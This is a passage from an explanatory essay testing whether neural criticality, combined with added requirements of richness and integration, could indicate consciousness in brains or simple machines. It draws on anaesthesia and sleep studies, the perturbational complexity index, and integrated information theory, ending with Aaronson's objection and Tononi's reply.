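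Some of these conflicts may arise because an anaesthetized cortex does not stay in one state. Its neurons sometimes fire together and sometimes more independently, and the overall level of firing fluctuates more when they fire together. Lotfi, Fontenele and Feliciano (2020), in *Signatures of brain criticality unveiled by maximum entropy analysis across cortical states*, summarize an earlier experiment by Fontenele and colleagues (2019), who found consistent signs of a phase transition at an intermediate level of this fluctuation. This was the only level at which both the avalanches and the correlations over time satisfied the stricter scaling relations. Two laboratories could therefore record the same kind of animal and get conflicting results because the cortex was in different states.

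Lotfi and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a statistical model of firing in rats under urethane, a long-lasting anaesthetic. After they rescaled the results for each animal, the cortex's distance from criticality depended on its state in the same way in every rat. A rat's cortex can thus move toward or away from the critical point without the rat waking up. If these rats had no experiences, criticality is not sufficient for consciousness, even in a brain that can be conscious.

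*Subsampled directed-percolation models explain scaling relations experimentally observed in the brain* (2020) attributes the scaling to a simple process, in which activity spreads at random from unit to unit and can die out, combined with the fact that experimenters record only some of the units. If that is right, brains share this scaling with systems about as simple as a sandpile.

Sleep causes similar difficulties. *Spike Avalanches Exhibit Universal Dynamics across the Sleep-Wake Cycle* (2011) compares freely behaving animals with anaesthetized ones. Avalanche sizes followed a power law with a cutoff under anaesthesia, but a lognormal distribution fit them well in the freely behaving animals. Other scaling properties were stable across waking, dreaming sleep and slow-wave sleep, the deep stage in which people are least likely to report experiences, but broke down under anaesthesia. So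 the anaesthetized animals looked closer to critical by one measure, and the other measures grouped deep sleep with waking.

In people, some whole-night sleep recordings show avalanches that look much the same in deep sleep, although the activity's long-range correlations over time change. Gervais and colleagues also cite recordings from electrodes inside the brains of five patients with epilepsy, in which avalanches were largest in slow-wave sleep, smaller in waking and smallest in dreaming sleep. The researchers who made those recordings suggested that slow-wave sleep was closest to the critical state.

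*Avalanche analysis from multi-electrode ensemble recordings* (2012) reports no clear power law in cats, monkeys or humans, awake or asleep. Avalanche sizes based on the firing of up to 160 individual neurons were closer to exponential. Voltage dips seemed to give a power law, but so did upward peaks, as in Touboul and Destexhe's controls, and stricter statistics confirmed neither. This result challenges the claim that criticality is necessary for consciousness, but not the claim that it is sufficient. It could also reflect how few of the brain's neurons any electrode array can record.

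### How consistent the studies are

Gervais and colleagues found 49 studies of criticality in altered states of consciousness published up to February 2022. Of these, 21 used avalanches, 13 used correlations over long periods, and the rest used at least six other measures. The review concludes that most altered states depart from criticality, but that most studies could not determine the direction. The tentative consensus is that deep sleep is subcritical, seizures are supercritical, and psychedelics bring the brain closer to the critical point than ordinary waking does.

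The results are most consistent for humans under general anaesthesia. All the studies in the review that made people unconscious with an anaesthetic reported a departure from criticality. However, *Scale-Free Functional Connectivity of the Brain Is Maintained in Anesthetized Healthy Participants* reports that a scale-free pattern in the brain's network of correlated regions survived in seven volunteers lightly sedated with propofol, but not in seven patients who were awake but showed no sign of awareness. This pattern concerns how many connections each region has, so it is less closely related to avalanche statistics.

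The largest avalanche study of disorders of consciousness compared 171 patients with only 12 healthy people. The patients' avalanches departed from a power law. But 94 of the patients were minimally conscious or emerging from that condition, so they had shown some signs of awareness. The difference could therefore reflect brain damage as much as unconsciousness. Damage and unconsciousness are easier to separate when the same patients recover, as in Toker and colleagues' study, but only four patients in that study did.

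Some fully conscious people's brains also seem to move away from criticality. Experienced meditators had weaker long-range correlations while concentrating than while resting with their eyes closed, although in a study of 17 beginners, meditation brought the avalanche exponent closer to its critical value. A low dose of ketamine, which causes a psychedelic experience without anaesthesia, reduced the pair correlation function in 15 volunteers. Wilting and Priesemann cite a study in which focused attention made activity subcritical. When eight healthy adults stayed awake for 40 hours, their avalanches gradually departed from the critical pattern, which returned after they slept. A tired person is surely more conscious than a sleeping one, so in this case the critical state has more to do with rest than with consciousness.

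Part of the inconsistency comes from the measures. *Why Brain Criticality Is Clinically Relevant* describes two studies of long-range correlations under anaesthesia, one of which found an increase and the other a decrease. Toker and colleagues found that anaesthesia made the cortex of macaques less stable, while another group had earlier reported that it became more stable. Both groups used some of the same recordings, which made up two of the four data sets in the earlier report. However, the earlier group defined stability by whether activity would grow without limit, while Toker and colleagues defined it by whether activity was sensitive to small disturbances.

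The review's searches all included the word "criticality", so they would have missed studies that measured the same things under other names, and researchers who find no evidence of criticality may be less likely to use the word. The review also appears to reverse the results of the 2011 study of spike avalanches, attributing the power law to the awake animals. Its general conclusion does not depend on that one study, but a simple count of supporting studies would be unreliable.

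Another reason avalanche statistics may separate conscious states poorly is that they leave out where an avalanche goes. An avalanche that activates 20 sites at the back of the brain counts the same as one that activates 20 sites spread across it. Rabuffo, Sorrentino and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous neuronal avalanches as a correlate of access consciousness*, suggest that awareness depends on which networks an avalanche recruits and when. They propose that the brain collects information between large avalanches and becomes aware of it during one. An experimenter could test this by showing people an image so faint that they notice it half the time. People should notice it less often when it appears during a large avalanche than when it appears between avalanches. If they are right, only some avalanches in a conscious brain contribute to awareness, and the exponents cannot show which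 ones.

Clinicians can also use measures other than criticality. Ping, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *A methodological guideline for consciousness assessment via neural electrophysiological activity*, list criticality as one of six approaches to assessing consciousness from an EEG. They found several features particularly effective at distinguishing minimally conscious patients from unaware ones, including how steeply the signal's strength falls with frequency and how well the frontal and parietal regions of the brain are connected. Maschke and colleagues found that this steepness correlates strongly with their criticality measures. It might reflect criticality, but it is equally possible that anaesthesia slows the EEG and that this slowing changes all the measures together.

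### From brains to machines

Even a perfect match between criticality and consciousness in human brains would not carry over to machines, partly because of how these studies are designed. Maschke and colleagues compared each person on the drug with the same person before the drug. This isolates the effect of the brain's state, but it provides no evidence about what criticality does in a system without a brain's other features.

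In the brain-state comparison, Toker and colleagues expressed each subject's chaos score relative to that subject's normal waking score, which reduces differences between people and between recording methods. Doing the same with a machine would require a recording from a time when it was known to be conscious, so the question of whether the machine can be conscious would already have to be settled.

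How strongly passing an avalanche test supports consciousness in a machine depends on what we compare the machine with. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose 90% of recordings from conscious brains pass the test, and 50% of those from unconscious brains do. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly a pass favours consciousness, is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. For an unresponsive patient with an even chance of being conscious, a pass raises the probability to 64%, which could be useful alongside other tests.

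Now apply the same ratio to a machine that has a 1% chance of being conscious. The probability after a pass is

(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.018,

or about 1.8%. Ten independent tests of the same strength would multiply the odds by 1.8 ten times and raise the probability to 78%. But the tests are far from independent. Most of the measures that Maschke and colleagues used were highly correlated with one another, and in a critical system all the avalanche criteria come from the same underlying state. Passing ten of them is therefore much weaker evidence than ten separate discoveries would be.

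Even the rise to 1.8% depends on pass rates taken from brains. For a machine, the calculation should use the pass rates of conscious and unconscious machines. Nobody knows the first rate, since there is no machine that everyone agrees is conscious. The second could be high among devices of the kind in question, because engineers often tune them towards criticality to improve their computing. If unconscious devices pass as often as conscious systems do, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the probability stays at 1% whatever the test shows. If 95% of the unconscious devices pass and only 90% of conscious systems do, a pass lowers the probability slightly, to about 0.95%.

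## Adding a requirement of richness

A defender of a criticality theory can answer the simple-system objection by requiring a conscious system to be rich as well as critical, meaning that it can enter a large number of distinguishable states. A person can have an enormous variety of experiences, while a chip with 32 neurons presumably could not support a comparable variety. Criticality and richness together might then be enough for consciousness.

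### Richness in existing theories

In ConCrit, Algom and colleagues already link the richness of experience to the entropy of a brain's repertoire of activity patterns. Entropy here measures the variety of structured patterns the brain can produce in response to inputs, not randomness. It covers every pattern available to the brain, including those it isn't using at the moment.

They expect the repertoire to be largest near the critical point and to shrink on either side. But this compares a network only with itself at other settings. A tiny network's repertoire may also peak near its critical point and still be tiny. To exclude the chip, a defender needs an absolute threshold for richness, and a peak at the critical point doesn't supply one.

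Carhart-Harris, Leech and colleagues (2014) proposed the entropic brain hypothesis in *The entropic brain*. In its current form, the hypothesis holds that an experience feels broader when the brain's spontaneous activity is less predictable, at least within the brain's normal working range. Carhart-Harris (2026) reviews the evidence in *The entropic brain today*. Entropy usually falls in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and during seizures. It rises in dreaming sleep and under psychedelics, where larger increases often go with reports of richer experience.

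There are exceptions. A low dose of nitrous oxide made human brain signals less complex. When a woman in a minimally conscious state took psilocybin mushrooms, her brain's entropy rose and she lifted her legs in a way nobody had seen from her before, but her scores on standard assessments of consciousness didn't improve. In a commentary on the original paper, Papo (2016) questioned whether entropy alone can indicate the quality of consciousness.

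### Entropy and Lempel-Ziv complexity

The Shannon entropy of a system whose states have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

measured in bits. A system that is equally likely to be in any of eight states has an entropy of 3 bits. If it spends 93% of its time in one state and 1% in each of the other seven, the entropy is only 0.56 bits. Entropy therefore depends both on how many states there are and on how evenly the system uses them.

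Estimating entropy takes enough observations to learn how often each state occurs, which is hopeless for a whole brain. Lempel-Ziv complexity needs only one recording. The algorithm reads a string of digits from left to right and cuts it into chunks. Each chunk continues for as long as it copies something earlier in the string, and ends with the first digit that breaks the copy. The string 0101010101010101 needs three chunks, because everything after the first two digits repeats what came two places before. The string 0110100010111001 also has eight ones and eight zeros, but it needs seven:

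```
0 | 1 | 01010101010101
0 | 1 | 10 | 100 | 0101 | 1100 | 1
```

A string that needs more chunks is harder to compress. Carhart-Harris compares a low-complexity signal to the speech of a language learner who keeps repeating the same few words.

Algom and colleagues point out that one complex signal does not imply a large repertoire. A music player that can play only one recording of static produces a very complex signal, but its repertoire has an entropy of zero. A panel of ten switches produces only simple, constant patterns, but it has 1,024 of them, so its repertoire has an entropy of 10 bits if all are equally likely.

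### The perturbational complexity index

The most successful measure of this kind combines Lempel-Ziv complexity with a deliberate disturbance. Casali, Gosseries and colleagues (2013) introduced the perturbational complexity index, or PCI, in *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior*. They wanted to detect consciousness in patients who cannot respond. The procedure has four steps:

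1. A magnetic coil sends a brief pulse into the cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the brain's response over the next 300 ms. The experimenters repeat the pulse a couple of hundred times and average the responses.
2. Software estimates where in the cortex the signals came from, and a statistical test keeps only the activity that the pulse reliably caused. The result is a table of ones and zeros, with a row for each location and a column for each moment.
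3. The Lempel-Ziv algorithm compresses the table.
4. The experimenters normalize the result by the entropy of the table's ones and zeros. A table in which a tenth of the entries are ones has 0.47 bits per entry, compared with 1 bit if half are, so it is easier to compress whatever its pattern. Normalizing keeps the score from depending simply on how much of the cortex responded.

A brain can get a low score because its response to a pulse is local or because the response is widespread but uniform. One volunteer showed both kinds of response in deep sleep. When the volunteer was awake, a pulse produced a score of 0.51. In deep sleep, the same pulse caused only a brief, local response, with a score of 0.21. A stronger pulse activated much of the sleeping cortex, but so uniformly that the score was still only 0.23.

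Across 32 healthy people, scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.67 during wakefulness and from 0.12 to 0.31 in deep sleep or under anaesthesia. Two patients who were fully aware but could move only their eyes scored between 0.51 and 0.62, and six in a vegetative state scored between 0.19 and 0.31. Minimally conscious patients scored between 0.32 and 0.49.

Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016), in *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, looked for the best cutoff in 150 people who could later say whether they had been conscious. One value separated the conscious from the unconscious conditions without error. A perfect result is less surprising when researchers choose the cutoff to fit the same people, but the cutoff also identified 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients outside that group. According to *Beyond the brain*, an unresponsive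 patient who scores above about 0.31 is likely to recover well. That value is also the highest score that Casali and colleagues found in an unconscious person.

Nine of 43 patients in a vegetative state also scored in the conscious range. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these patients may have a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour does not show. That is plausible, but the patients cannot confirm it.

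### Predicting the index from criticality

Maschke and colleagues expected PCI to be highest near the critical point. A pulse should fade quickly in a subcritical brain and spread everywhere in much the same way in a supercritical one, so either response should compress well. They had PCI measurements from 15 volunteers, both awake and under anaesthesia, and tried to predict each person's highest score from the resting EEG alone. Nearly every measure of criticality correlated with PCI.

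A statistical model combining all the measures predicted the scores of people whose data were not used to fit it, with an average error of 0.065. A threshold of 0.35 perfectly separated conscious from unconscious recordings, using either the predicted or the real scores. *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* also presents a large-scale brain model in which the same dynamical regime can produce both complex responses and complex spontaneous activity.

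The prediction is less precise than it sounds. In Casali and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of PCI scores was 0.05 among awake people and 0.04 among unconscious ones. A model based only on whether someone was conscious, which predicted the average score for that state, would be wrong by about 0.03 to 0.04 in a similar group. Maschke and colleagues' measures clearly detect the same change of state as PCI, but it is much less clear that they can explain why one awake person scores higher than another.

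They also measured a repertoire directly, by collecting the distinct spatial patterns in each person's avalanches. The repertoire became smaller and less diverse under propofol and xenon, but not under ketamine, which left people dreaming. This is good evidence that richness is associated with consciousness within a human brain. But multiscale entropy, which measures unpredictability over several timescales, rose when people lost consciousness. Maschke and colleagues note that measures of randomness may keep rising beyond the critical point, into the chaotic phase.

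### How rich the simple devices are

Thirty-two neurons that each either fire or stay silent have about 4.3 billion possible patterns in one time bin, so they carry at most 32 bits. They would reach that limit only if each fired in half of all bins, independently of the others. On the chip, each fires in only about one bin in 32, which lowers the maximum to 6.4 bits, equivalent to 85 equally likely patterns. Correlations between neurons lower it further, because knowing what some are doing makes the others easier to predict.

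The chip's learning rule is a problem for the idea that entropy peaks at the critical point. The rule keeps firing rates roughly constant, and among networks with the same firing rates, entropy is highest when neurons fire independently. Bringing the chip closer to criticality makes its neurons more dependent on each other, so the entropy of its patterns should fall. The quantity that grows near the critical point must be something other than entropy, such as the variety of responses to different inputs.

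The figure also depends on how long a state lasts. In 300 ms of its own time, the span that PCI covers, the chip passes through 192 bins and could have an entropy of up to about 1,200 bits. A defender who thinks the chip is not rich enough to be conscious has to say which figure is relevant.

| System | Memory or units | Entropy at one moment |
|---|---|---|
| 32-neuron chip | 32 on-off neurons | At most 6.4 bits at its actual firing rate |
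| Coin with two counters | 20 bits | At most 20 bits |
| Sandpile circuit, 32 by 32 | 2,048 bits | About 1,750 bits |
| 2,048 fair coins | 2,048 coins | 2,048 bits |

The sandpile is far richer than the chip. Its 2,048 bits allow 2^2048 configurations between avalanches. Some of these, such as any with two adjacent empty cells, never recur once the pile has reached its steady state. Dhar proved that the rest are equally likely, and this grid has about 2^1750 of them. Requiring a minimum entropy could exclude the coin with its counters, and perhaps the chip, but not sandpiles in general, because their entropy grows with the size of the grid.

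An obvious reply is that these configurations represent only the number of grains in each cell. Carhart-Harris makes a related point by calling the bits in a brain signal "potential" information, because a signal isn't informative until someone or something decodes it. The sandpile does decode its own state in a minimal sense, since the arrangement of grains determines where the next avalanche goes. It also registers its input. On this grid, a grain produces a different configuration for each of the 1,024 cells where it can land, so comparing the pile before and after shows where it fell.

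An engineer could connect a camera to the circuit and let the bright parts of the image determine where grains land. The configurations would then carry information about the scene, though few people would think that the camera had made the sandpile conscious. To exclude this system, a defender could require a system to use its states as representations, for instance to recognize an object and act on it. That requirement may well be sensible, but it concerns how a system uses its states, and counting them cannot show that.

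A narrower requirement, that a system's final state depend on the order of its inputs, would exclude the standard sandpile. People meet this requirement, since they can easily tell a melody from the same notes rearranged, but Dhar showed that the sandpile's final configuration is the same whatever order the grains land in. In some sandpiles with a slightly different toppling rule, however, the order does affect the final configuration, so the requirement would not exclude them.

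### Noise and the nine-neuron network

Very simple systems can also be rich in the sense of having high entropy. The 2,048 coins in the table have more entropy than the sandpile, and no system with the same number of on-off parts can have more than the coins. Carhart-Harris distinguishes type 1 complexity, which is entropy and is highest for pure noise, from type 2 complexity, which requires structure. A critical system can have both. The entropic brain hypothesis rests mainly on type 1, and Carhart-Harris acknowledges that researchers have yet to find a measure of type 2 that tracks an aspect of consciousness as reliably as type 1 measures do. A defender who wants to exclude the coins needs a measure of type 2.

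One early candidate came from Giulio Tononi and Gerald Edelman, who in 1998 proposed looking for a group of neurons that interact strongly with each other, only loosely with the rest of the brain, and have many internal states. Herzog and colleagues designed a network of nine neurons to meet this criterion. It has three clusters of three neurons, with links between clusters that can be as weak as one likes. Each neuron's state consists of p bits, which could represent different firing rates or patterns. The three neurons in a cluster agree on these bits one at a time by majority vote, taking 100 ms for the first, 50 ms for the second, 25 ms for the third and so on. The total is

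100 + 50 + 25 + … + 200/2^p < 200 ms,

however large p is. Each cluster can therefore agree on any number of bits within a fifth of a second, which gives it a high index of complexity.

Real neurons could not do this for large p, because the tenth vote would last 0.2 ms, which is shorter than a single spike. But electronic parts that complete a vote in 1.5 billionths of a second could reach p = 27, so the timing problem does little to rule out a machine built on the same plan. The three neurons in a cluster also end up with identical states, so together they have no more variety than one alone, and all the richness comes from the assumption that a single neuron can have 2^p states.

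### Structured richness that the system causes

The best reply is that richness counts only if it is structured and the system itself produces it. PCI applies this requirement because, according to Casali and colleagues, it measures only information from deterministic interactions within the brain, so noise barely affects it. A pulse has no reliable effect on 2,048 independent coins, so PCI would have no response to compress.

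This reply rules out noise but not every simple critical system. Maschke and colleagues cite experiments on cultured cortex in which the variety of responses to a stimulus was greatest at the same balance of excitation and inhibition that produced scale-free avalanches. Cultured neurons can therefore have structured richness that peaks at criticality.

The outcome for a sandpile would depend on how one ran the test. Dropping a grain on the same cell of the same configuration causes the same avalanche every time, and that avalanche may be large and irregular. If the pile keeps changing between trials, as a brain does, the avalanches differ, and their average is a smooth pattern that fades with distance and compresses well.

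Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tried a similar measure on small artificial agents that moved around a grid and had to remember cues. Some had a workspace, a small shared memory that broadcast its contents to the part of the agent that chose its actions. Phua injected noise into the agents and compressed the activity that followed to measure its complexity. The agents with a workspace scored lower than simpler ones, although they should have scored higher if complexity reflected how tightly a system's parts work together. Phua attributes this to activity becoming repetitive when everything depends on the same few numbers. Noise and outright failure could also raise the score. Phua does not consider any of the agents conscious, and warns against assuming that such an index means the same thing in a machine as in a brain.

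None of these proposals derives a threshold from theory. In 2007, Herzog and colleagues asked exactly how much complexity would be sufficient for consciousness, on which mathematical measure, and why. PCI provides a measure and a cutoff that works very well for human brains, but researchers set the cutoff by comparing people's scores with their reports. Nothing explains why consciousness should begin near 0.31 rather than 0.2 or 0.5. Carhart-Harris suggests that the entropy principle may extend to non-biological systems with "sufficient complexity", but doesn't specify an amount.

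Applying the human cutoff to machines would give absurd results. A shift register, for example, can be a row of 20 one-bit memory cells in which a single logic gate computes each new bit from two of the old ones. With the right wiring, it produces more than a million bits before repeating. Suppose a pulse resets the register to a fixed value, and its bits then switch 1,000 lamps on or off at 300 successive moments. The device causes the response, which is the same every time, but no stretch of 20 bits occurs twice, so the Lempel-Ziv algorithm can barely compress it. The score would be about 0.9, well above that of any person Casali and colleagues tested.

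A defender could object that the panel has only one response, and so no repertoire despite its high score, but the same 20 cells produce about a million different responses if each pulse sets a different starting value. A better objection is that the lamps never affect one another. Casali and colleagues say that PCI is largely insensitive to patterns imposed by a common driver, yet a common driver produces the lamps' entire score. A requirement of richness, however strict, therefore can't exclude the panel without a further requirement about how a system's parts interact.

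## Adding a requirement of integration

A defender of a criticality theory can exclude the shift register's panel of lamps by requiring integration, meaning that a conscious system as a whole does or carries something that its separate parts do not. Experience seems to have this kind of unity, since a person who looks at a red ball sees one object rather than a separate colour and shape.

Avalanche statistics don't measure integration. Avalanches in Touboul and Destexhe's unconnected neurons had exponents close to those of a critical system, even though removing half of the neurons would not have affected the other half.

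### Integrated information

The best-known measure of integration comes from Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT). IIT identifies the amount of consciousness in a system with its integrated information, written Φ or φ (phi). Roughly, this is how much the present state of the whole system determines about its past and future, beyond what its parts determine separately.

Suppose two units, A and B, are each on or off, and all four combinations are equally likely. The table shows how much their present state reveals about their next state under three different rules.

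| Rule | Both units together | A about itself | B about itself | Integrated information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each unit copies the other | 2 bits | 0 | 0 | 2 bits |
| Each unit keeps its own state | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| A copies B, and B keeps its own state | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |

Under the first rule, A's next state depends only on B, so A's present state doesn't help predict it. The pair's next state can be predicted perfectly from the pair's present state, so all the information belongs to the whole. Under the third rule, influence runs in only one direction, just as the register controls the lamps without being affected by them.

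A larger system can be divided in many ways. IIT uses the division that makes the least difference, because if some division makes no difference, the system is really two systems.

Versions of the measure differ considerably. The subtraction in the table can give a negative result when both parts carry the same information, so a revised version, Φ^R, adds the duplicated information back. Instead of subtracting, IIT 3.0, the version used in most of the calculations below, replaces the signals that cross a cut with random noise and measures how far the probabilities of past and future states shift. It does this for every group of units to give each a small φ value, then combines these values into big Φ for the whole system.

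A network of five units has 31 such groups, while one of 32 units has more than four billion. Aguilera (2019), in *Scaling Behaviour and Critical Phase Transitions in Integrated Information Theory*, puts the practical limit for IIT 3.0 at about a dozen on-off units, so an exact Φ for the 32-neuron chip cannot be computed in practice.

### Small networks near a critical point

Integration should be high near a critical point. *Consciousness as a State of Matter* (2014), by the physicist Max Tegmark, illustrates why with a model magnet, a square grid of 2,500 atoms that can each point up or down. Its version of Φ is the information that the two sides of a cut share, at the cut where they share least. At very high temperatures the atoms are independent, so Φ is zero. At very low temperatures they all point the same way, so the two sides share only one bit, which is whether the atoms point up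 or down. In between, Φ can grow with the length of the cut, which is the square root of the number of atoms, or 50 here.

Tegmark speculates that the conscious part of the brain is also near a critical temperature. The grid's Φ is largest when the aligned patches are only a few atoms wide, whereas at the critical point there are patches of every size. Φ therefore probably peaks near the critical point, not exactly at it.

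In *The Emergence of Integrated Information, Complexity, and ‘Consciousness’ at Criticality*, Popiel, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2020) calculated the Φ of IIT 3.0 for 159 five-unit networks. Every unit was linked to every other with a random positive strength, and the units behaved like the atoms of a magnet. The researchers ran each network at 200 temperatures. The variance of Φ, which measures how much Φ fluctuated as the network ran, peaked at the critical temperature. Φ itself changed with temperature much as magnetization does, and it could be high in colder, more ordered networks, where it hardly fluctuated.

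Popiel and colleagues conclude that the critical point gives the "best" conscious experience, because Φ is both large and responsive there. IIT doesn't support that conclusion, because it equates the amount of consciousness with Φ, not with how much Φ varies. The networks also have only five units, far too few for a sharp transition, so their "critical temperature" is just the temperature at which their magnetization fluctuated most.

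Φ^R peaks at the transition where a set of coupled oscillators begins to synchronize, according to *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity* (2021). It is zero when the oscillators run out of step and small once they are fully in step. *Criticality as a Determinant of Integrated Information Φ in Human Brain Networks* (Kim and Lee, 2019) used a proxy for Φ and found that it correlated with criticality, both in a brain model and in EEG recordings from people under different levels of anaesthesia.

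Criticality may not be required, however. *Information dynamics of in silico EEG Brain Waves* (2023) reports that Φ^R, measured on only 12 neurons of a simulated network, peaked both at a continuous transition and at a looser one with no exact critical point.

### Very large networks

The clearest link between integration and criticality comes from *Integrated information in the thermodynamic limit* (Aguilera and Di Paolo, 2018), which studied a network of infinitely many on-off units that all influence one another equally. The total influence on each unit has strength J. If the average state of the units is m, from −1 (all off) to 1 (all on), the next average is tanh(Jm). For J up to 1, the average settles at zero. Above 1, the units align, and just above it m is about √(3(J − 1)), so J = 1 is the critical point.

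In a network of N units, the least damaging cut isolates a single unit, which lowers the effective strength from J to J(1 − 1/N). Each unit's average state then shifts by about (J/N) × dm/dJ. Adding up the shifts of all N units, with a factor of ½ from the definition of the measure, gives

φ = (J/2) × |dm/dJ| ≈ √3 / (4√(J − 1)).

φ is about 4 when J is 1% above the critical point, about 43 when it is 0.01% above, and it grows without limit as J approaches 1 from above. In effect, φ measures how strongly the whole network reacts to losing one unit, and that sensitivity is greatest at the critical point. Below the critical point φ is zero, because the units of an infinite network are independent there.

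Except at the critical point, φ stays finite however large the network is. *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) concludes that φ per unit shrinks to zero as a network grows, unless the network is critical. This is a good argument that being near a critical point helps large systems stay integrated, and perhaps that they need to be near one, but it is not an argument that critical systems are conscious.

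Aguilera and Di Paolo also asked where an integrated system ends. They split the network into an "agent", whose units influence one another, and an "environment", whose units interact only with the agent. Near the critical point, the agent's φ is proportional to its internal coupling, and the φ of agent and environment together is proportional to the product of the two couplings between them. At the critical point, the internal coupling and this product add up to 2. If each coupling between agent and environment is 0.8, the product is 0.64 and the internal coupling is 1.36, so the agent alone is more integrated. If each is 1.2, the product is 1.44 and the internal coupling is 0.56, so agent and environment together are more integrated. Under IIT, a system's boundary lies where integration is greatest, so a critical device with strong two-way links to its surroundings might not count as a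 conscious system on its own.

### How the result depends on the measure

These calculations used modified versions of several of IIT's rules. Aguilera later tested the changes one at a time in similar networks of up to 256 units and found that the critical point can't be detected with the unmodified rules of IIT 3.0.

| Choice | IIT 3.0 | Effect on φ | Aguilera's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| When noise enters the cut connections | At the first step only | Over long periods, zero at the critical point and highest in ordered networks | At every step |
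| Probabilities of past states | All equal | Highest far inside the ordered phase | The network's actual long-run probabilities |
| Units outside the group being measured | Random noise or frozen | The peak moves to another coupling strength, or stops growing with size | Normal activity |

With all three alternatives in place, φ keeps growing with network size at the critical point, and so does Φ, even when divided by the number of groups. But Aguilera also tried the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is used in many other versions of Φ. With that measure, the peak near the critical point got lower as the network grew.

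Aguilera argues that a good measure of integration should detect a critical transition, because critical systems combine local variety with global coordination. This is a reasonable way to design a measure, but if a measure is chosen partly because it detects criticality, its peak at the critical point is not independent evidence that criticality produces what IIT means by consciousness.

### Critical integration and simple systems

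Aguilera and Di Paolo (2021), in *Critical integration in neural and cognitive systems*, propose replacing power laws with integration. Critics had complained that you can't tell from a power law how a system is organized or what makes it cognitive. In reply, Aguilera and Di Paolo redefine criticality as a system's susceptibility to changes in its own integration, and they expect cognitive agents to have this susceptibility.

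Requiring integration improves on the avalanche criteria. It should exclude the unconnected neurons, because there are no connections to cut, and the lamps, because they have no effect on anything else in the device. But it does not exclude simple systems. The network whose φ grows without limit consists of identical units that follow one rule with one adjustable number, which makes it about as simple as a sandpile. Aguilera concedes that it is open to debate whether such a toy model should have diverging integration.

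The sandpile circuit probably has some integration too. Grains move in both directions between neighbouring cells, so cutting the grid anywhere changes what happens on both sides. A defender could set a minimum φ, but would need a reason for choosing that number, as with richness. And if φ is what separates conscious systems from unconscious ones, it is no longer clear what criticality adds.

### Synergy on the 32-neuron chip

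The chip's Φ must be zero when all the synapses carry outside input. It can rise above zero only when some of them connect neurons on the chip, and no one can calculate its exact value in that case. These connections also bring the chip closer to criticality.

Cramer and colleagues measured several simpler quantities. As the chip approached criticality, pairs of neurons shared more information, and a neuron's past activity became more informative about its own present activity and that of other neurons. The memory held in pairs of neurons, summed over all delays, increased almost a hundredfold. Traces of an outside input lasted longer in a single neuron, about 60 ms compared with 20 ms, but were weaker, so the total information about the input stayed about the same.

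They also broke down the information that two neurons' past activity gives about the present activity of one of them. Unique information comes from only one neuron's past, redundant information is available from either, and synergistic information is available only from both together. The standard example of synergy is an XOR gate, which turns on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. If the inputs are random, knowing one of them doesn't help predict the output, but the two together determine it.

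All these components grew as the chip approached criticality, but synergy grew only slightly. Synergy was the largest component when outside input was strong, but redundancy overtook it near the critical point. The unique contributions were about a tenth the size of either. Moving the chip towards criticality therefore mainly made its neurons duplicate one another's information, and defenders of integration are not looking for duplication.

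Even a large rise in synergy would not establish a large Φ. An XOR gate has one bit of synergy, but its output has no effect on its inputs, so the gate and its inputs together have a Φ of zero. Synergy also describes how two sources jointly predict a third quantity in a recording, whereas Φ depends on what would happen to the entire network if it were cut at its weakest point. Two identical chips in separate rooms could each contain many synergistic pairs, but together they would have no integrated information.

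### Synergy in the visual cortex

The balance between synergy and redundancy may be different in a brain. Rajpal, Stefens and colleagues (2026), in *Synergy mediates long-range correlations in the visual cortex near criticality*, recorded thousands of neurons at once in awake mice. They made five recordings while the mice watched moving stripes and five with nothing to watch. When the mice watched the stripes, their neurons' activity was correlated over a distance about 0.6 mm longer, as one would expect if the cortex had moved closer to a critical point.

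Synergy between pairs of neurons also extended 0.057 mm farther during the stripes, on a scale of about 1.2 mm, while the range of redundancy did not change significantly. In a model magnet, both ranges increase near the critical point. Rajpal and colleagues suggest that the brain regulates these interactions in more complex ways than such simple models do.

If that is right, selective growth in synergy might distinguish a cortex from a simple critical system. But the effect was small, redundancy was still much stronger than synergy overall, and the researchers acknowledge that attention or arousal could have lengthened the correlations. All the mice were awake, so the experiment doesn't show whether synergy changes when they lose consciousness.

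### Aaronson's objection and Tononi's reply

IIT faces its own version of the simple-system objection. In 2014, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson took up a challenge from Tegmark to back up doubts about the theory with a calculation. In *Why I Am Not An Integrated Information Theorist (or, The Unconscious Expander)*, he set out to find a network that has a very high Φ but does nothing anyone would call intelligent, let alone conscious.

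Because Φ depends on the least damaging cut, a network with high Φ must have no weak point. An expander is a network in which each unit has only a few links, but any division into two large parts cuts many of them. If the units are simple logic gates that mix their inputs thoroughly, every such cut destroys a lot of information. Aaronson's *Giulio Tononi and Me* gives the example of a circuit that decodes a Reed-Solomon code, a standard method of correcting errors in stored data. According to IIT, a large enough circuit of this kind would be far more conscious than a human.

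A plain square grid of XOR gates can also meet the integration requirement, though less efficiently. Cutting a grid with 1,000 gates on each side in half severs at least about 1,000 links, and enlarging the grid raises that number without limit. In *What Is IIT?*, Pautz (2018) likewise considers arbitrarily high integration in simple systems a problem for the theory.

Aaronson (2019) recounts in *The Search for Physical Correlates of Consciousness* that Tononi, in his reply, accepted that the grid would be conscious. Tononi's view was that the intuition that a grid is too simple to be conscious does not count against a theory that starts from the basic features of experience and works out what a physical system needs in order to have them.

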